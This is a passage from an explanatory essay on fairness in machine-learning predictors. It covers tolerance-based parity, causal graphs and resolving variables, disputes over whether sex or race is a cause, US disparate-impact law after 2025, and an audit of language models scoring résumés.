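- **Average gap.** Subtract the same amount from the gap at every rank, stopping at zero.
- **Root-mean-square gap.** Multiply the gap at every rank by the same fraction.
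- **Largest gap.** Cap the gap at the tolerance and leave smaller gaps unchanged.

Here is what each rule would do to our lender's original score if the lender set the tolerance at half the original distance. The entries are the men's score minus the women's at each rank. (The theory assumes continuous scores, so the lender would have to break ties at random.)

| Rank within group | Original | Average gap halved | Root-mean-square gap halved | Largest gap halved |
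|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% to 40% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 40% to 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 60% to 80% | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Top 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Added squared error | 0 | 0.0050 | 0.0060 | 0.0048 |

Exact parity would add 0.024, while the half-and-half score adds 0.038. Halving the distance costs a quarter of the price of exact parity or less. For the root-mean-square rule, the reason is that

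added squared error = r₀ × r₁ × (D − ε)²,

where r₀ and r₁ are the groups' shares of the population, D is the original distance and ε is the tolerance. The first reductions in the gap are cheap, and the last ones are expensive.

The adjustment keeps the population's average score at each rank unchanged, so the smaller group's scores have to move further. If women were 5% of applicants, 95% of the narrowing of the gap between men's and women's scores at each rank would come from changes to women's scores. In a simulation with three groups, the scores of the smallest group (20% of the population) moved almost three times as far as those of the largest (50%).

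Wang and colleagues then predicted the logarithm of income for 207,019 adults in California, using 2018 census survey data. They compared white adults with everyone else. The ordinary model explained 58.2% of the variation in log income (R² = 0.5817). Aiming for exact parity reduced the parity gap on new data by more than 90% and lowered R² by 0.0078, or 1.34% of its original value. Allowing a gap of up to about half the original avoided about 61% of that loss.

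Some of this small loss may come from reconstructing scores from estimated ranks rather than from fairness, since R² jumps by about 0.0008 when the program stops doing so and returns the original predictions. The loss is also small because the groups' predictions were already fairly close relative to the spread of incomes. By the formula above, removing a gap twice as large would lose four times as much accuracy.

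With white, Black and Asian adults as three separate groups, the largest gap between any two groups fell by 71%, while R² fell by 1.73%. The largest gap on new data was always between Black and Asian adults, so an audit that compared each group only with white adults would have missed it.

Adjusting decisions can lower accuracy more. In a simulated yes-or-no task, reducing the largest gap by about a third lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 74.6%. Aiming for exact parity lowered it to 70.2%.

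Charpentier, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Fair regression under localized demographic parity constraints*, preserve accuracy by requiring parity only at chosen thresholds or quantiles. They note that pay-reporting laws often focus on medians and quartiles, and lending audits on approval rates at a cut-off. Their method fixes the share of each group that scores below each chosen threshold and changes the original scores as little as possible.

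Suppose our lender wants to approve 55 men and 55 women at a threshold of 0.5. It can raise 15 women's scores from 0.2 to just above the threshold and lower 15 men's scores to 0.5. This adds about 0.0095 to the squared error, compared with 0.024 for parity at every threshold. But the mean scores would still differ by 0.13, and if the lender later moved its threshold to 0.7, approval rates would differ by 35 percentage points. Localized parity therefore makes sense only for a lender that knows which thresholds it will use.

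### Starting from a calibrated score

A lender could also start with a calibrated score and look for the most accurate decisions that satisfy predictive parity. Benger and Ligett propose a method for this that requires only the scores and each person's group.

Let p be the share of approved applicants who repay and q the share of refused applicants who would have repaid. For each group, Benger and Ligett work out which pairs (p, q) some decision rule can achieve. They then look for the best pair achievable for both groups.

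For our lender, the best such rule is the threshold of 0.7 from the earlier example. It is right 74% of the time, compared with 77% for the threshold of 0.5.

Predictive parity has a price in demographic parity too. If a lender approves a share μ of a group, the group's base rate is μp + (1 − μ)q. Subtracting one group's equation from the other's gives

gap in approval rates = base-rate gap / (p − q).

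Since p − q can't exceed 1, the approval gap is at least as large as the base-rate gap. At the threshold of 0.7, p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, so the approval gap is 0.20 / 0.5 = 0.40, compared with 0.30 at the threshold of 0.5. A lender that insists on predictive parity for its decisions therefore moves further from demographic parity than its calibrated score required.

### What a tolerance cannot express

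In the employer example, setting a tolerance can give exactly the same predictions as the causal choices. Men's predicted salaries are $7,000 higher than women's at every rank. With a tolerance of $4,000, Wang and colleagues' rule lowers each man's prediction by $1,500 and raises each woman's by $1,500. Everyone's prediction is then 2 × education − 1.5, which is also the best prediction for an employer that allows the path through education and forbids the direct one. A tolerance of $3,000 gives the same predictions as allowing only the direct path.

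At exact parity, the rule has a mean squared error of 16.25, the same as keeping the residual of education and splitting the error between the groups. No predictor that satisfies parity can have a lower error here, so a non-causal method could not give up less accuracy.

The predictions match because sex shifts everyone's salary by the same amount. When its effect varies from person to person, the methods can disagree about who should benefit. Suppose half the men and half the women in a company are engineers and the rest are teachers. Being a woman lowers an engineer's pay but has no effect on a teacher's. The table shows average pay in thousands of dollars, along with two sets of predictions:

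| Employees | Actual pay | Causal prediction, with no direct effect of sex | Non-causal prediction, with exact parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male engineers | 50 | 47 | 48 |
| Female engineers | 44 | 47 | 45 |
| Male teachers | 46 | 46 | 45 |
| Female teachers | 46 | 46 | 48 |

Both sets of predictions satisfy demographic parity. The causal predictions add 4.5 to the mean squared error and the non-causal ones add 2.5, so the non-causal method gives up less accuracy here. But it predicts $3,000 less for a female engineer than for a male one, which preserves half of the pay gap that the causal method removes. It offsets this by predicting $3,000 more for a female teacher than for a male one, although their actual pay is the same.

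This happens because the non-causal method uses only ranks. Teachers are the better-paid half of the women, so it matches them with the better-paid half of the men, who are engineers. Lowering the tolerance would shrink the gap between the groups, but the method would still not take into account that the unfairness was in engineers' pay. The tolerance sets how much difference to keep, without specifying which differences to keep or why.

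In return, the employer needs only a score and each person's group to set a tolerance. It doesn't need a causal graph or any assumption about what someone's salary would have been if their sex were different. Wang and colleagues say explicitly that they make no causal claim about where a disparity comes from. An employer that prefers the causal predictions has to know that sex itself, not something missing from its records, lowers engineers' pay.

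## What if the causal graph is wrong?

So far we have assumed that the lender knows the right causal graph. In practice it has to choose one, and its data can't fully confirm that choice. A predictor exhibits unresolved discrimination if the protected attribute influences it along a path with no resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, in general, no criterion computed from the joint distribution of the protected attribute, features, outcome and prediction can show whether a predictor has this problem. This holds even for the best possible predictor.

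### Two worlds with the same data

The proof compares two worlds, each with two features, X₁ and X₂. In both, the protected attribute A and the outcome Y take the values −1 and 1, and half the people are in each group.

In the first world, A influences X₁, and X₁ alone determines the chance of the outcome:

P(Y = 1) = expit(2X₁)

X₂ = X₁ − A.

In the second world, A influences the outcome directly, the outcome influences X₂, and X₁ comes last:

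P(Y = 1) = expit(2A)

X₂ = Y + noise

X₁ = A + X₂.

X₁ might be salary in the first world. In the second, it might be a credit bureau's index that takes each person's payment record and adds a bonus for members of one group.

If X₁ has a suitable distribution in the first world, the two worlds produce identical data. In both, 88% of one group and 12% of the other have the outcome, someone with X₁ = 0.5 has a 73% chance of it, and the best score is expit(2X₁).

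Now let X₁ be a resolving variable. In the first world the score uses X₁, so every path from A to the score passes through it. In the second world the natural inputs are A and X₂, because X₁ adds nothing once we know both. The paths A → score and A → Y → X₂ → score avoid X₁, so the score exhibits unresolved discrimination.

The second verdict is a little fragile because a lender in that world could compute the same score from X₁ alone. Under a literal reading of the definition, the discrimination would then disappear, although nobody's score had changed. The real difference between the worlds is how X₁ came about. Calling X₁ resolving means accepting a salary difference in the first world and a bonus for group membership in the second.

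The example also violates faithfulness, the assumption that rules out exact coincidences between causal effects. When faithfulness holds, data can sometimes identify the correct graph, but they usually only narrow the possibilities to a set of graphs. Our loan graph shows how much can still depend on which of them we choose.

### An arrow drawn backwards

In the loan graph, education influences salary. Perhaps salary influences education instead, because people with higher salaries can afford evening degrees. A graph with that one arrow reversed fits any data that the original fits, so no statistical test on these variables can tell them apart.

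When education is the only resolving variable, the woman with 13 years of education and a $35,000 salary has a different adapted salary under each graph. Under the original graph, it is $38,000, as we found earlier. Under the reversed graph, sex is the only direct cause of salary, so the lender compares her with all women and then with all men. Women average $31,000 and men $38,000. She earns $4,000 more than the average woman, so her adapted salary is $4,000 more than the average man's, or $42,000.

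The lender makes the same moral judgement under both graphs, but $4,000 of the salary gap remains under one and none under the other. If no variable is resolving, her adapted record is 15 years and $42,000 whichever way the arrow points.

### A variable that only looks like a mediator

Hidden common causes can do more damage. Suppose poor health causes people both to work shorter hours and to default, while hours themselves have no effect on repayment. Women work shorter hours for reasons unrelated to health. The lender records hours but not health.

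On a standardised scale, let health H and the noise ε be independent, each with a standard normal distribution, and let

hours = H − A + ε

P(Y = 1 | H) = Φ(H).

Half the men and half the women repay, so the base-rate gap is zero. From its records, the best estimate the lender can make is

P(Y = 1 | hours, A) = Φ((hours + A)/√6).

People who work longer hours repay more often, and among people with the same hours, women repay more often than men. The lender therefore draws hours as a mediator and adds a direct arrow from sex to repayment. It judges the difference in hours to be legitimate but not the direct effect, so it makes hours a resolving variable and sets A to 0 for everyone. The resulting score is Φ(hours/√6).

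| Hours | Mean score, men and women | Parity gap at 0.5, in points | Women's repayment rate at a score of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not resolving | 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| Resolving | 0.50, 0.36 | 26.0 | 66% |

If hours is not treated as a resolving variable, the predictor satisfies both demographic parity and calibration, which is possible because the base rates are equal. Treating hours as resolving moves the predictor away from both criteria, although it was supposed to move it towards calibration.

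Plečko and Bareinboim's path-by-path test wouldn't catch the mistake. Using the lender's graph, the test would estimate a 13.8-point effect through hours on both the score and repayment, so the predictor would pass even though hours actually have no effect on repayment.

The lender might become suspicious because its two estimated effects, one through hours and one direct, cancel exactly. But the same data could also arise if longer hours really did help people repay and women were more reliable at any given number of hours. The predictor would then be doing what the lender intended. The lender could tell these two explanations apart only with information about something like health.

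### When the protected attribute has causes of its own

Plečko and Meinshausen's demographic parity result assumes that the protected attribute has no causes. If it does have causes, a designer can mistake their effects for effects of the attribute.

In Synthetic A, the earlier simulation with five features, suppose the group difference in one feature comes from the region where people grew up, and that region also affects which group they belong to. A designer who wants to remove only what group membership *causes* should leave that feature unadapted, which would give a parity gap of 4.3 points. A designer who mistakes the feature for an effect of membership would adapt all five, which closes the gap but raises group 1's calibration error from 14.0 to 17.5 points. This mistake moves the predictor as far as changing the status of one resolving variable would.

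The way people enter a dataset can have a similar effect. Plečko and Meinshausen attribute the age and race differences between men and women in the Adult income data to biased sampling. Adaptation would leave age and race unchanged. The women in the sample are younger, and younger people tend to earn less, so a predictor could give women lower scores even with no resolving variables.

Their remedy of keeping only white people and matching ages makes the data fit the graph better, but it also removes every black woman from the sample. The results therefore provide no evidence about a group that fairness auditors would probably want to examine.

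### What survives a false counterfactual

Claims about individuals require quantile preservation, although the parity guarantee doesn't. As a man, our applicant would have 15 years of education if she kept her rank, 13 if ranks reversed, and 14 on average if her rank as a man were unrelated to her rank as a woman.

Plečko and Meinshausen argue that unmeasured influences such as genes and parenting would stay the same if someone's sex were different. Their argument makes the first answer more plausible but doesn't make it testable.

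Exact parity is also robust to some errors in the graph. If the lender adapts every feature one by one, each time comparing people who match on all the features already adapted, the women's records end up with the men's joint distribution regardless of the order. Calibration needs no adaptation. A lender can therefore aim for either without knowing which feature causes which, but it needs the graph for positions between them, where it has to remove some influences and keep others.

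### Can an algorithm find the graph?

Ten variables can form about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ different causal graphs. *Causal discovery* algorithms search for graphs that fit the data, but they make different assumptions and can return different graphs.

*Causal Humility* (Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues, 2026) ran three causal discovery algorithms on the same features of the Adult data. The PC algorithm starts with every pair of variables linked and removes links by testing for independence. FCI works similarly but allows for hidden common causes. GES adds and removes arrows to improve a measure of fit. The researchers looked for paths from race, sex, age and marital status to income, counting a path only if the algorithm had settled the direction of every arrow in it.

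- **PC** found a direct arrow from sex to income, and further paths through marital status, family relationship, type of employer and weekly hours.
- **GES** found far fewer arrows. It kept a direct path from sex to income but had no directed path from race.
- **FCI** found a fully directed path only from marital status. It left the direction of most other relationships unsettled.

No path from a protected attribute to income was fully directed in all three graphs. PC and GES both found a direct arrow from sex to income, and FCI's unsettled arrows don't contradict it. FCI allows for explanations that PC and GES rule out by assumption, so it reaches fewer firm conclusions. The differences between the graphs still matter when choosing resolving variables. With the PC graph, a designer would have to decide whether to treat marital status and working hours as resolving, since both may carry sex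 differences in income.

Zanna and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration. They didn't check the graphs against expert knowledge or measure how a predictor's fairness would change from one graph to another. Their main point is that "we found no path from race to income with this method" is a much weaker claim than "race does not affect income", and that the first can easily turn into the second as a finding passes from analysts to managers.

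To prevent this, they propose attaching a *Causal Card* to every causal claim about fairness. It has six entries:

1. the decision and the exact claim
2. the graph or graphs considered
3. important assumptions and omissions
4. whether the finding holds under plausible alternatives
5. its status: stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved
6. what the organisation will do as a result.

The card for the Adult example lists discrimination, inherited wealth and unequal access to education among the influences missing from the data, and gives the status as "assumption-sensitive / unresolved". The researchers have not tested whether organisations would use such cards well.

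Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*. They resample the data many times, run a causal discovery algorithm on each sample and keep all the resulting graphs rather than choosing one. They then change each person's protected attribute under every graph and report how much the predictions vary.

In a simulation with two features, specifying only that the protected attribute comes first in the causal order reduced the number of collected graphs from 327 to 109. For a logistic regression, the average variance in people's counterfactual scores fell from 0.0126 to 0.0006. The researchers also report finding well-known biases in the Adult and COMPAS data with high confidence, even with minimal background knowledge. Basic facts, such as that a job can't cause someone's sex, may therefore resolve much of the disagreement between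 graphs.

But graphs can agree and still be wrong. The most stable results in the simulation came from forbidding any arrow from the protected attribute to the first feature. The variance fell to 0.0001, but the measured discrimination fell too. An auditor who wrongly forbade a real arrow could get a narrow confidence interval around the wrong answer. *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) takes the less demanding approach of learning only the arrows between groups of variables and leaving those inside each group unspecified.

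### How large could the error be?

A few studies have measured the effect of using a wrong graph. Kareem and Çeliktaş (2026), in *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems*, simulated 10,000 credit applicants and measured how many decisions would change if sex changed along forbidden paths only. In a version where sex directly affected the outcome, the figure was 43.0%. When they left the direct arrow out of the graph, it fell to 1.2%, hiding almost all of the discrimination. When they instead added an arrow that didn't belong, the figure barely changed, at 44.5%. On this evidence, an auditor who is unsure about an arrow should include it.

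They also carried out a *sensitivity analysis* to test how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to overturn a finding. They added an artificial hidden variable, increased its strength in steps and recalculated the result each time. At the strongest setting, the lower end of the 95% interval was about 21%, well above the 5% they treat as acceptable. On a real dataset of 1,000 German loan applicants, their estimate was 20.4%, and the lower end of the interval never fell below 17.2%.

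These results show robustness only to the strengths tested. The German estimate also relies on the assumption of a direct arrow from sex to the outcome, the kind of assumption that mattered most in the simulation.

Giving up on causal graphs wouldn't remove the problem, because a parity gap measured without a graph still depends on records that describe the right people accurately. *The Fragility of Fairness* (Fawkes, Andrews and Fishman, 2024) applied sensitivity analysis to common parity measures, using 14 standard datasets and three kinds of classifier, and found that even minor biases in a dataset could undermine a fairness assessment.

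### Is sex a cause at all?

All of this assumes that some causal graph is right. In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue that no graph with an arrow from sex to department choice or career goals can be right. They dispute *modularity*, the assumption that we can change one arrow in a graph without affecting what the others mean.

They compare sex to being Catholic. We could draw arrows from "Catholic" to attending Sunday Mass and believing in papal infallibility, but these are part of what being Catholic is, not effects of it. One person can skip Mass and still be Catholic. But if all Catholics went to synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing, and we couldn't expect it to have the same effects.

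Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say the same of sex as a social status. They see the fact that more men than women applied to study mathematics at Berkeley as part of what being a man or a woman means in our society. To isolate the direct effect of sex on admission, a causal analyst imagines men and women applying to the same departments. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that sex would have a different meaning in a society where they did, so we may learn little from the answer about discrimination in ours.

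They support this with a thought experiment about earlobes. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is being irrational, and perhaps unkind. Rejecting them would be discrimination in the usual sense only if earlobes already shaped people's education, careers and standing. Acting on sex is therefore a special kind of wrong because of the supposed side effects of sex.

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, reach a similar conclusion about race. To ask what would have happened if a Latina applicant had been white, we need to know what race is. If races don't exist, there is nothing to change. If race is a product of history and power, we can't change it for one person while keeping the rest of her life the same. The question is easiest to make sense of if race is a biological trait, a view they regard as scientifically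 outdated. They list ten sets of questions to answer before using such counterfactuals, including who decides what race means and what a random variable leaves out.

Even if the causal graph is wrong, the lender can still adapt women's records to the men's distribution, and its predictions will still satisfy parity. But it can no longer justify calling $3,000 of the salary gap the direct effect of sex and $4,000 the effect of education. Without that division, it has no causal reason to stop at any particular point between parity and calibration.

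One common reply is to change what the decision-maker perceives. In a 2004 experiment, researchers sent employers CVs with randomly assigned names, and CVs with white-sounding names received 50% more calls for interviews. This didn't require imagining how an applicant's life would have been different. Kilbertus and colleagues likewise suggest intervening on proxies such as names, because it is hard to say what intervening on race or gender would involve. They warn that this still requires a causal graph. For example, subtracting the average salary for each first name would remove differences between men and women even if names had no effect on pay.

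Rahmattalabi and Xiang (2022), in *Promises and Challenges of Causality for Ethical Machine Learning*, develop this reply by asking when the perception happens. Variables settled before that moment count as background, while those settled afterwards may reflect discrimination. If interviewers mark women down, comparing men and women with the same interview score will hide the bias. Choosing a later moment puts more variables in the background and makes hidden common causes less of a worry, but the analysis can then no longer detect earlier discrimination.

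Kasirzadeh and Smart reject the appeal to perception because people don't agree on what they perceive race to be. Relying on perception also creates a problem for anyone choosing resolving variables. A loan officer learns an applicant's sex after her education and salary are settled, so both become legitimate background. The lender can then ask whether it treats men and women with the same record differently, but no longer whether it should pass on a pay gap. Rahmattalabi and Xiang allow for an earlier starting point, such as entry to college, but acknowledge that this makes the effects harder to estimate.

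*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) avoids modularity by using *backtracking* counterfactuals. This means working out what earlier circumstances would have had to be different for someone to belong to another group, rather than switching their race in isolation.

Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025) give the most direct answer to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*. They accept that society constructs race and still treat it as a cause. They use the example of a bird trained to peck at red objects. The bird pecks at a crimson object because the object is crimson, and also because it is red. These are two descriptions of one cause, and nobody could turn the object blue while keeping it crimson. They likewise describe race as a summary of lower-level facts about a person, so changing race always means changing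 some of those facts.

The designer then has to state which facts make up the protected attribute and which are its effects. If department choice is part of what sex is, it can't also be a separate variable that sex influences, so it can't be resolving in Kilbertus and colleagues' sense. If it is an effect, the earlier methods apply. Mossé and colleagues hold that deciding between the two takes normative judgement, which their framework makes explicit so that others can challenge it.

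## Who decides which variables are resolving?

Even when everyone accepts a causal graph, somebody has to decide which of its variables are resolving. A graph can show that sex influences salary partly through education, and data can show how large that influence is, but neither shows whether a lender should accept it. Plečko and Bareinboim write that social consensus and legal requirements usually determine which influences a predictor may keep. For some important variables there is no consensus, and US authorities have changed their reading of the law considerably since 2025.

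### Prior convictions

A court that uses predictions of reoffending has to decide whether prior convictions are resolving. In the COMPAS data from Broward County, differences in criminal records account for about 5 points of the 8-point gap between the two groups' reoffending rates, and removing their effect lowers AUC by about 12%. Plečko and Bareinboim imagine a court that forbids any effect of race through prior offences, but in an earlier paper they imagine a judge who allows it.

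People who would treat convictions as resolving can point out that a conviction records something a person did, and that a court has already examined the evidence. They can also object that adaptation would give two people with the same record different scores because of race. It lowered one non-white man's count from 17 prior offences to 13, but a white man with 17 would keep all of them. And if a score understates someone's risk, the harm may fall on the next victim.

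The case against is that heavier policing can give people longer records for the same conduct, as we saw earlier. Recorded reoffending depends on the police too, so a calibration check won't expose the problem. Here are two made-up explanations for the same records, with figures for group 0, then group 1:

| Explanation | Would reoffend | Share of reoffenders caught | Recorded reoffending |
|---|---|---|---|
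| Unequal policing | 40%, 40% | 50%, 75% | 20%, 30% |
| Unequal conduct | 40%, 60% | 50%, 50% | 20%, 30% |

A score calibrated to these records averages 0.20 for group 0 and 0.30 for group 1. This gap of 0.10 corresponds to no real difference in conduct if policing is unequal, and to only half of the real difference if conduct is unequal. Victim surveys, which don't depend on arrests, could help a court decide which explanation is closer to the truth.

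Better facts wouldn't end the disagreement, though. Someone could accept that conduct differs between groups and still think that a state which gave one group worse schools shouldn't hold the consequences against that group's members. The purpose of the score also matters. Counting convictions harms the group with longer records if a high score leads to detention, but helps that group if a high score leads to an offer of housing or drug treatment.

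Treating all convictions alike seems hard to defend. Police often learn of a robbery because the victim reports it, but they find most drug possession by searching people, so possession records depend much more on where police search. A court could treat robbery convictions as resolving and possession convictions as non-resolving, and cite this difference as its reason.

### The closest legal concept

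US employment lawyers face a similar question in cases of *disparate impact*, where a policy disadvantages one group more than others without mentioning race or sex. The Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact in Griggs v. Duke Power Co. in 1971, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Regarding Disparate-Impact Liability*. In 1991, Congress wrote it into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against job discrimination.

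Duke Power required a high-school diploma and passing scores on two aptitude tests for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more black workers than white ones, and the company hadn't shown that they were related to job performance. Education was the obvious resolving variable in our loan example, but Duke Power couldn't assume that it was acceptable.

A disparate-impact case has up to three stages, which Hinckley Allen's *DOJ and EEOC Shake Up Employment Discrimination Landscape* lists as follows:

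1. The worker shows that a particular practice produces a disparity.
2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and justified by business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by identifying an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

European Union law has a related test called *objective justification*. An employer may use a neutral criterion that disadvantages women only if the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary for achieving it. In its 1989 Danfoss ruling, the European Court of Justice in effect decided which mediators were resolving when it assessed an employer's pay criteria. The employer could reward length of service without any special justification, but it could reward training only if it showed that the training mattered for the specific tasks. In 2006 the court added that an employer must justify rewarding length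 of service too if a worker raises serious doubts about it.

### Where the law and the causal paths diverge

A court's verdict on a predictor can still differ from the result of a causal test, partly because a disparate-impact case starts from the size of a gap rather than its causes. Under the *four-fifths rule*, a common rough test, a disparity counts as evidence of a problem if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's. In Synthetic A, the earlier simulation with five features, a predictor with two resolving features approves 61% of group 0 and 52% of group 1, a ratio of 0.86, which passes. With three resolving features, group 1's rate falls to 48% and the ratio to 0.78, which fails. An employer might therefore never have to justify a practice with two resolving features but would have to justify one with three.

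Business necessity also depends on whether a criterion is relevant to the job, not on how the group difference arose. If schools turned girls away and the job requires schooling, an employer that requires it would probably win its case. Someone who considers the difference in schooling unjust could still refuse to call education resolving.

The search for a better alternative can conflict with Plečko and Bareinboim's rule. Two tests might predict job performance equally well, but one might produce half the gap between groups. A worker could win in court against an employer who used the test with the larger gap by pointing to the other one. But the rule requires an effect along an allowed path to match the effect on the real outcome, so the test with the smaller gap could violate the rule because its gap is too small.

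Fair data adaptation raises its own legal difficulty because it changes women's records but not men's. Since 1991, Title VII has forbidden employers to adjust employment test scores on the basis of race or sex. An employer would have to persuade a court that adjusting the inputs is different from adjusting the scores, which looks difficult.

### US policy since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". His order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy* (2025), directs all agencies to give enforcement of this liability low priority. The stated reason is that the threat of lawsuits pushes employers to balance their workforces by race. The order also affects our lender, because the agencies that enforce the Equal Credit Opportunity Act must review their pending cases. The Attorney General must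 determine whether federal law overrides state laws that impose this liability.

In a September 2025 memo, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close nearly all pending charges based only on unintentional discrimination. The workers would get letters allowing them to sue within 90 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). The law firm Venable's *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025) points out that they can still win under existing case law, which neither the order nor the memo changed.

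The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, reports that the department's Office of Legal Counsel would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. An employer could establish business necessity by showing only that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The office treats background checks and aptitude tests as job-related unless someone shows otherwise, although Duke Power lost its case over aptitude tests.

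The opinion also requires workers to show that the practice, rather than external factors, caused the disparity. If a court took this literally, a difference in education that arose before anyone applied for the job might count as external. The law would then not cover much of what causal researchers call an indirect effect.

Since 1978, the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures had required an employer whose procedure had an adverse impact to carry out a formal study showing that the procedure was related to the job, according to Mondaq. The Office of Personnel Management has removed references to the Guidelines from federal hiring rules. The EEOC planned to rescind its own part of them, with a final rule projected for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. It has sent the proposal to the White House for review, Law360 reported in *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate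 Impact Guidance*.

Courts don't have to follow the Justice Department's opinion. Former agency leaders have called it a risk to employers, as the law firm Husch Blackwell reported in *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026). An employer that relies on the opinion could still lose a private lawsuit.

This change also affected the use of prior convictions. On October 28, 2026, the EEOC voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records in hiring. The guidance had advised employers to consider how serious an offence was, how long ago it happened and what the job involved. Employers may keep any lawful practices they adopted in response to it. The commission's chair, Andrea Lucas, justified the vote by citing the Constitution and the limits Congress set on the agency's authority. The vote was not based on new evidence about how well convictions predict job performance.

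Some states have moved in the other direction. California's rules on automated employment decisions, which took effect in October 2025, require employers to keep the relevant records for four years. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. The Illinois legislature has in effect made that use of zip codes non-resolving, so employers there can't decide otherwise.

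### Résumé screening by language models

Researchers who audit language models have to make the same choice. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) studied models that score job applicants. They classified the mediators between an applicant's sex or race and the score, counting education and years of experience as job-relevant qualifications, and name and home state as demographic proxies. An effect through the qualifications might be defensible as business necessity, but they treated an effect through the proxies as impermissible.

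To estimate these effects, they needed résumés with realistic relationships between the variables. They took people's sex, race, age, state and education from 2023 US census survey data for five occupations. Work experience came from a second survey, and names that fitted each person's sex, age and race came from official name records. They then used fixed rules to turn these profiles into 60,884 résumés.

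The researchers asked four language models, and four models that also read images, to score each résumé from 0 to 100. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which newer systems have since overtaken. Combining the occupations, models, résumé formats and two protected attributes gave 120 cases, and 80 of these used résumés without a photo. A case can show more than one of these patterns:

| Pattern | Cases |
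|---|---|
| A direct effect, although the résumé didn't state sex or race | 49 of 80 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |
| An effect only through qualifications | 6 of 120 |
| An effect only through proxies | 6 of 120 |
| Direct and indirect effects that roughly cancel | 6 of 120 |

In the last row, an auditor who looked only at the total effect would have found nothing wrong. Adding a photo noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons.

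Yu and colleagues suggest that in the 49 cases the models inferred sex or race from clues such as names and used it directly. But names are proxies in the researchers' graph, so their influence should count as an effect through proxies. If a résumé reveals someone's sex only through variables on the two lists, the true direct effect is zero. The researchers merged rare categories of some variables before estimating the effects, so part of the signal in names may have been counted as a direct effect. This possible error matters little to an auditor who forbids both kinds of effect, but it makes the 49 cases weaker evidence of a separate problem.

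The division into qualifications and proxies matters more. Some women have fewer years of experience because they cared for children, and an auditor might not want to accept that difference. A home state could be relevant to a job that requires a local licence. In the 53 cases where both lists had an effect, moving one variable to the other list could change how much of the gap looks defensible. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their division is only one plausible choice and that deciding which paths are fair is a normative question.

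The résumés also come with no record of how well anyone did the job. The study can show that a model responds to education, but not whether it gives education the right weight or how well calibrated the scores are.

### Letting the user choose the paths

*Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) lets the user decide which variables are resolving. In its main example, an analyst wants stories about imaginary job applicants to test an employment service. The analyst doesn't want the stories to reproduce the direct effect of sex on salary, but is willing to keep the effect that comes through education.

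Their system first identifies the variables in the request and estimates how they are related in real population data. It then takes a causal graph from a library or has a language model propose one. The user chooses which direct, indirect and spurious effects to remove, and lists any variables whose paths should stay. The system adapts the data with fairadapt and draws a record from the result. A language model then turns the record into a story, but it doesn't choose the applicant's salary, which is already set in the record.

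The researchers tested this with four language models on three US surveys and a simulated population. When they removed all three effects and allowed no exceptions, the average gap in the final outcomes, such as salary and diabetes, fell from 6.56 to 0.54 percentage points. In the simulated population, women were 9.27 points more likely than men to earn under $50,000. When the researchers allowed the paths through education there, the remaining gap averaged 4.15 points.

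That 9.27-point gap is the sum of a direct effect of 6.65 points, an indirect effect of 6.96 and a spurious effect of −4.34. The spurious effect is negative because the women in this population tend to be older and older people earn more. A user who removed only the spurious effect, perhaps because it sounds the least legitimate, should expect the gap to grow to about 13.6 points.

The 4.15 points that remained are hard to interpret because, as Okanović and colleagues explain, their totals don't separate effects the user allowed from forbidden effects the system failed to remove. The system probably did leave some forbidden effects in place. When the researchers set out to remove only the direct effect, for which the user had made no exception, 2.25 of its 6.65 points remained.

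Technical conditions also restrict the user's choice. The simplest way to guarantee that the allowed effects are identifiable from the data is to allow every variable that the protected attribute influences and that affects an allowed variable. If education affects employment, a user who accepts the employment gap would then have to accept the education gap too. A user who considers only the employment gap fair can still specify that, but the method then relies on the assumption that people would keep their quantiles if their sex changed.

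In their ethics statement, Okanović and colleagues say that these choices require domain expertise and consideration of the affected groups, but the system leaves the choices to its user alone.

### Can an institution excuse any gap?

If the institution that profits from a predictor also chooses the resolving variables, it can choose the ones that suit it. In Synthetic A, accuracy rises from 76.8% with no resolving features to 80.0% with all five, so an employer has a reason to approve them all. The employer would then have an ordinary predictor with a 22-point parity gap and could claim that the gap is legitimate.

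Under Kilbertus and colleagues' definition, a path is acceptable if it passes through at least one resolving variable, so an employer may need only one broad variable, rather than a long list, to make much of sex's influence on the prediction count as acceptable. Suppose the employer lists "manager's rating" as resolving. If managers mark women down, their bias reaches the prediction along the path sex → rating → prediction, and the predictor still shows no unresolved discrimination.

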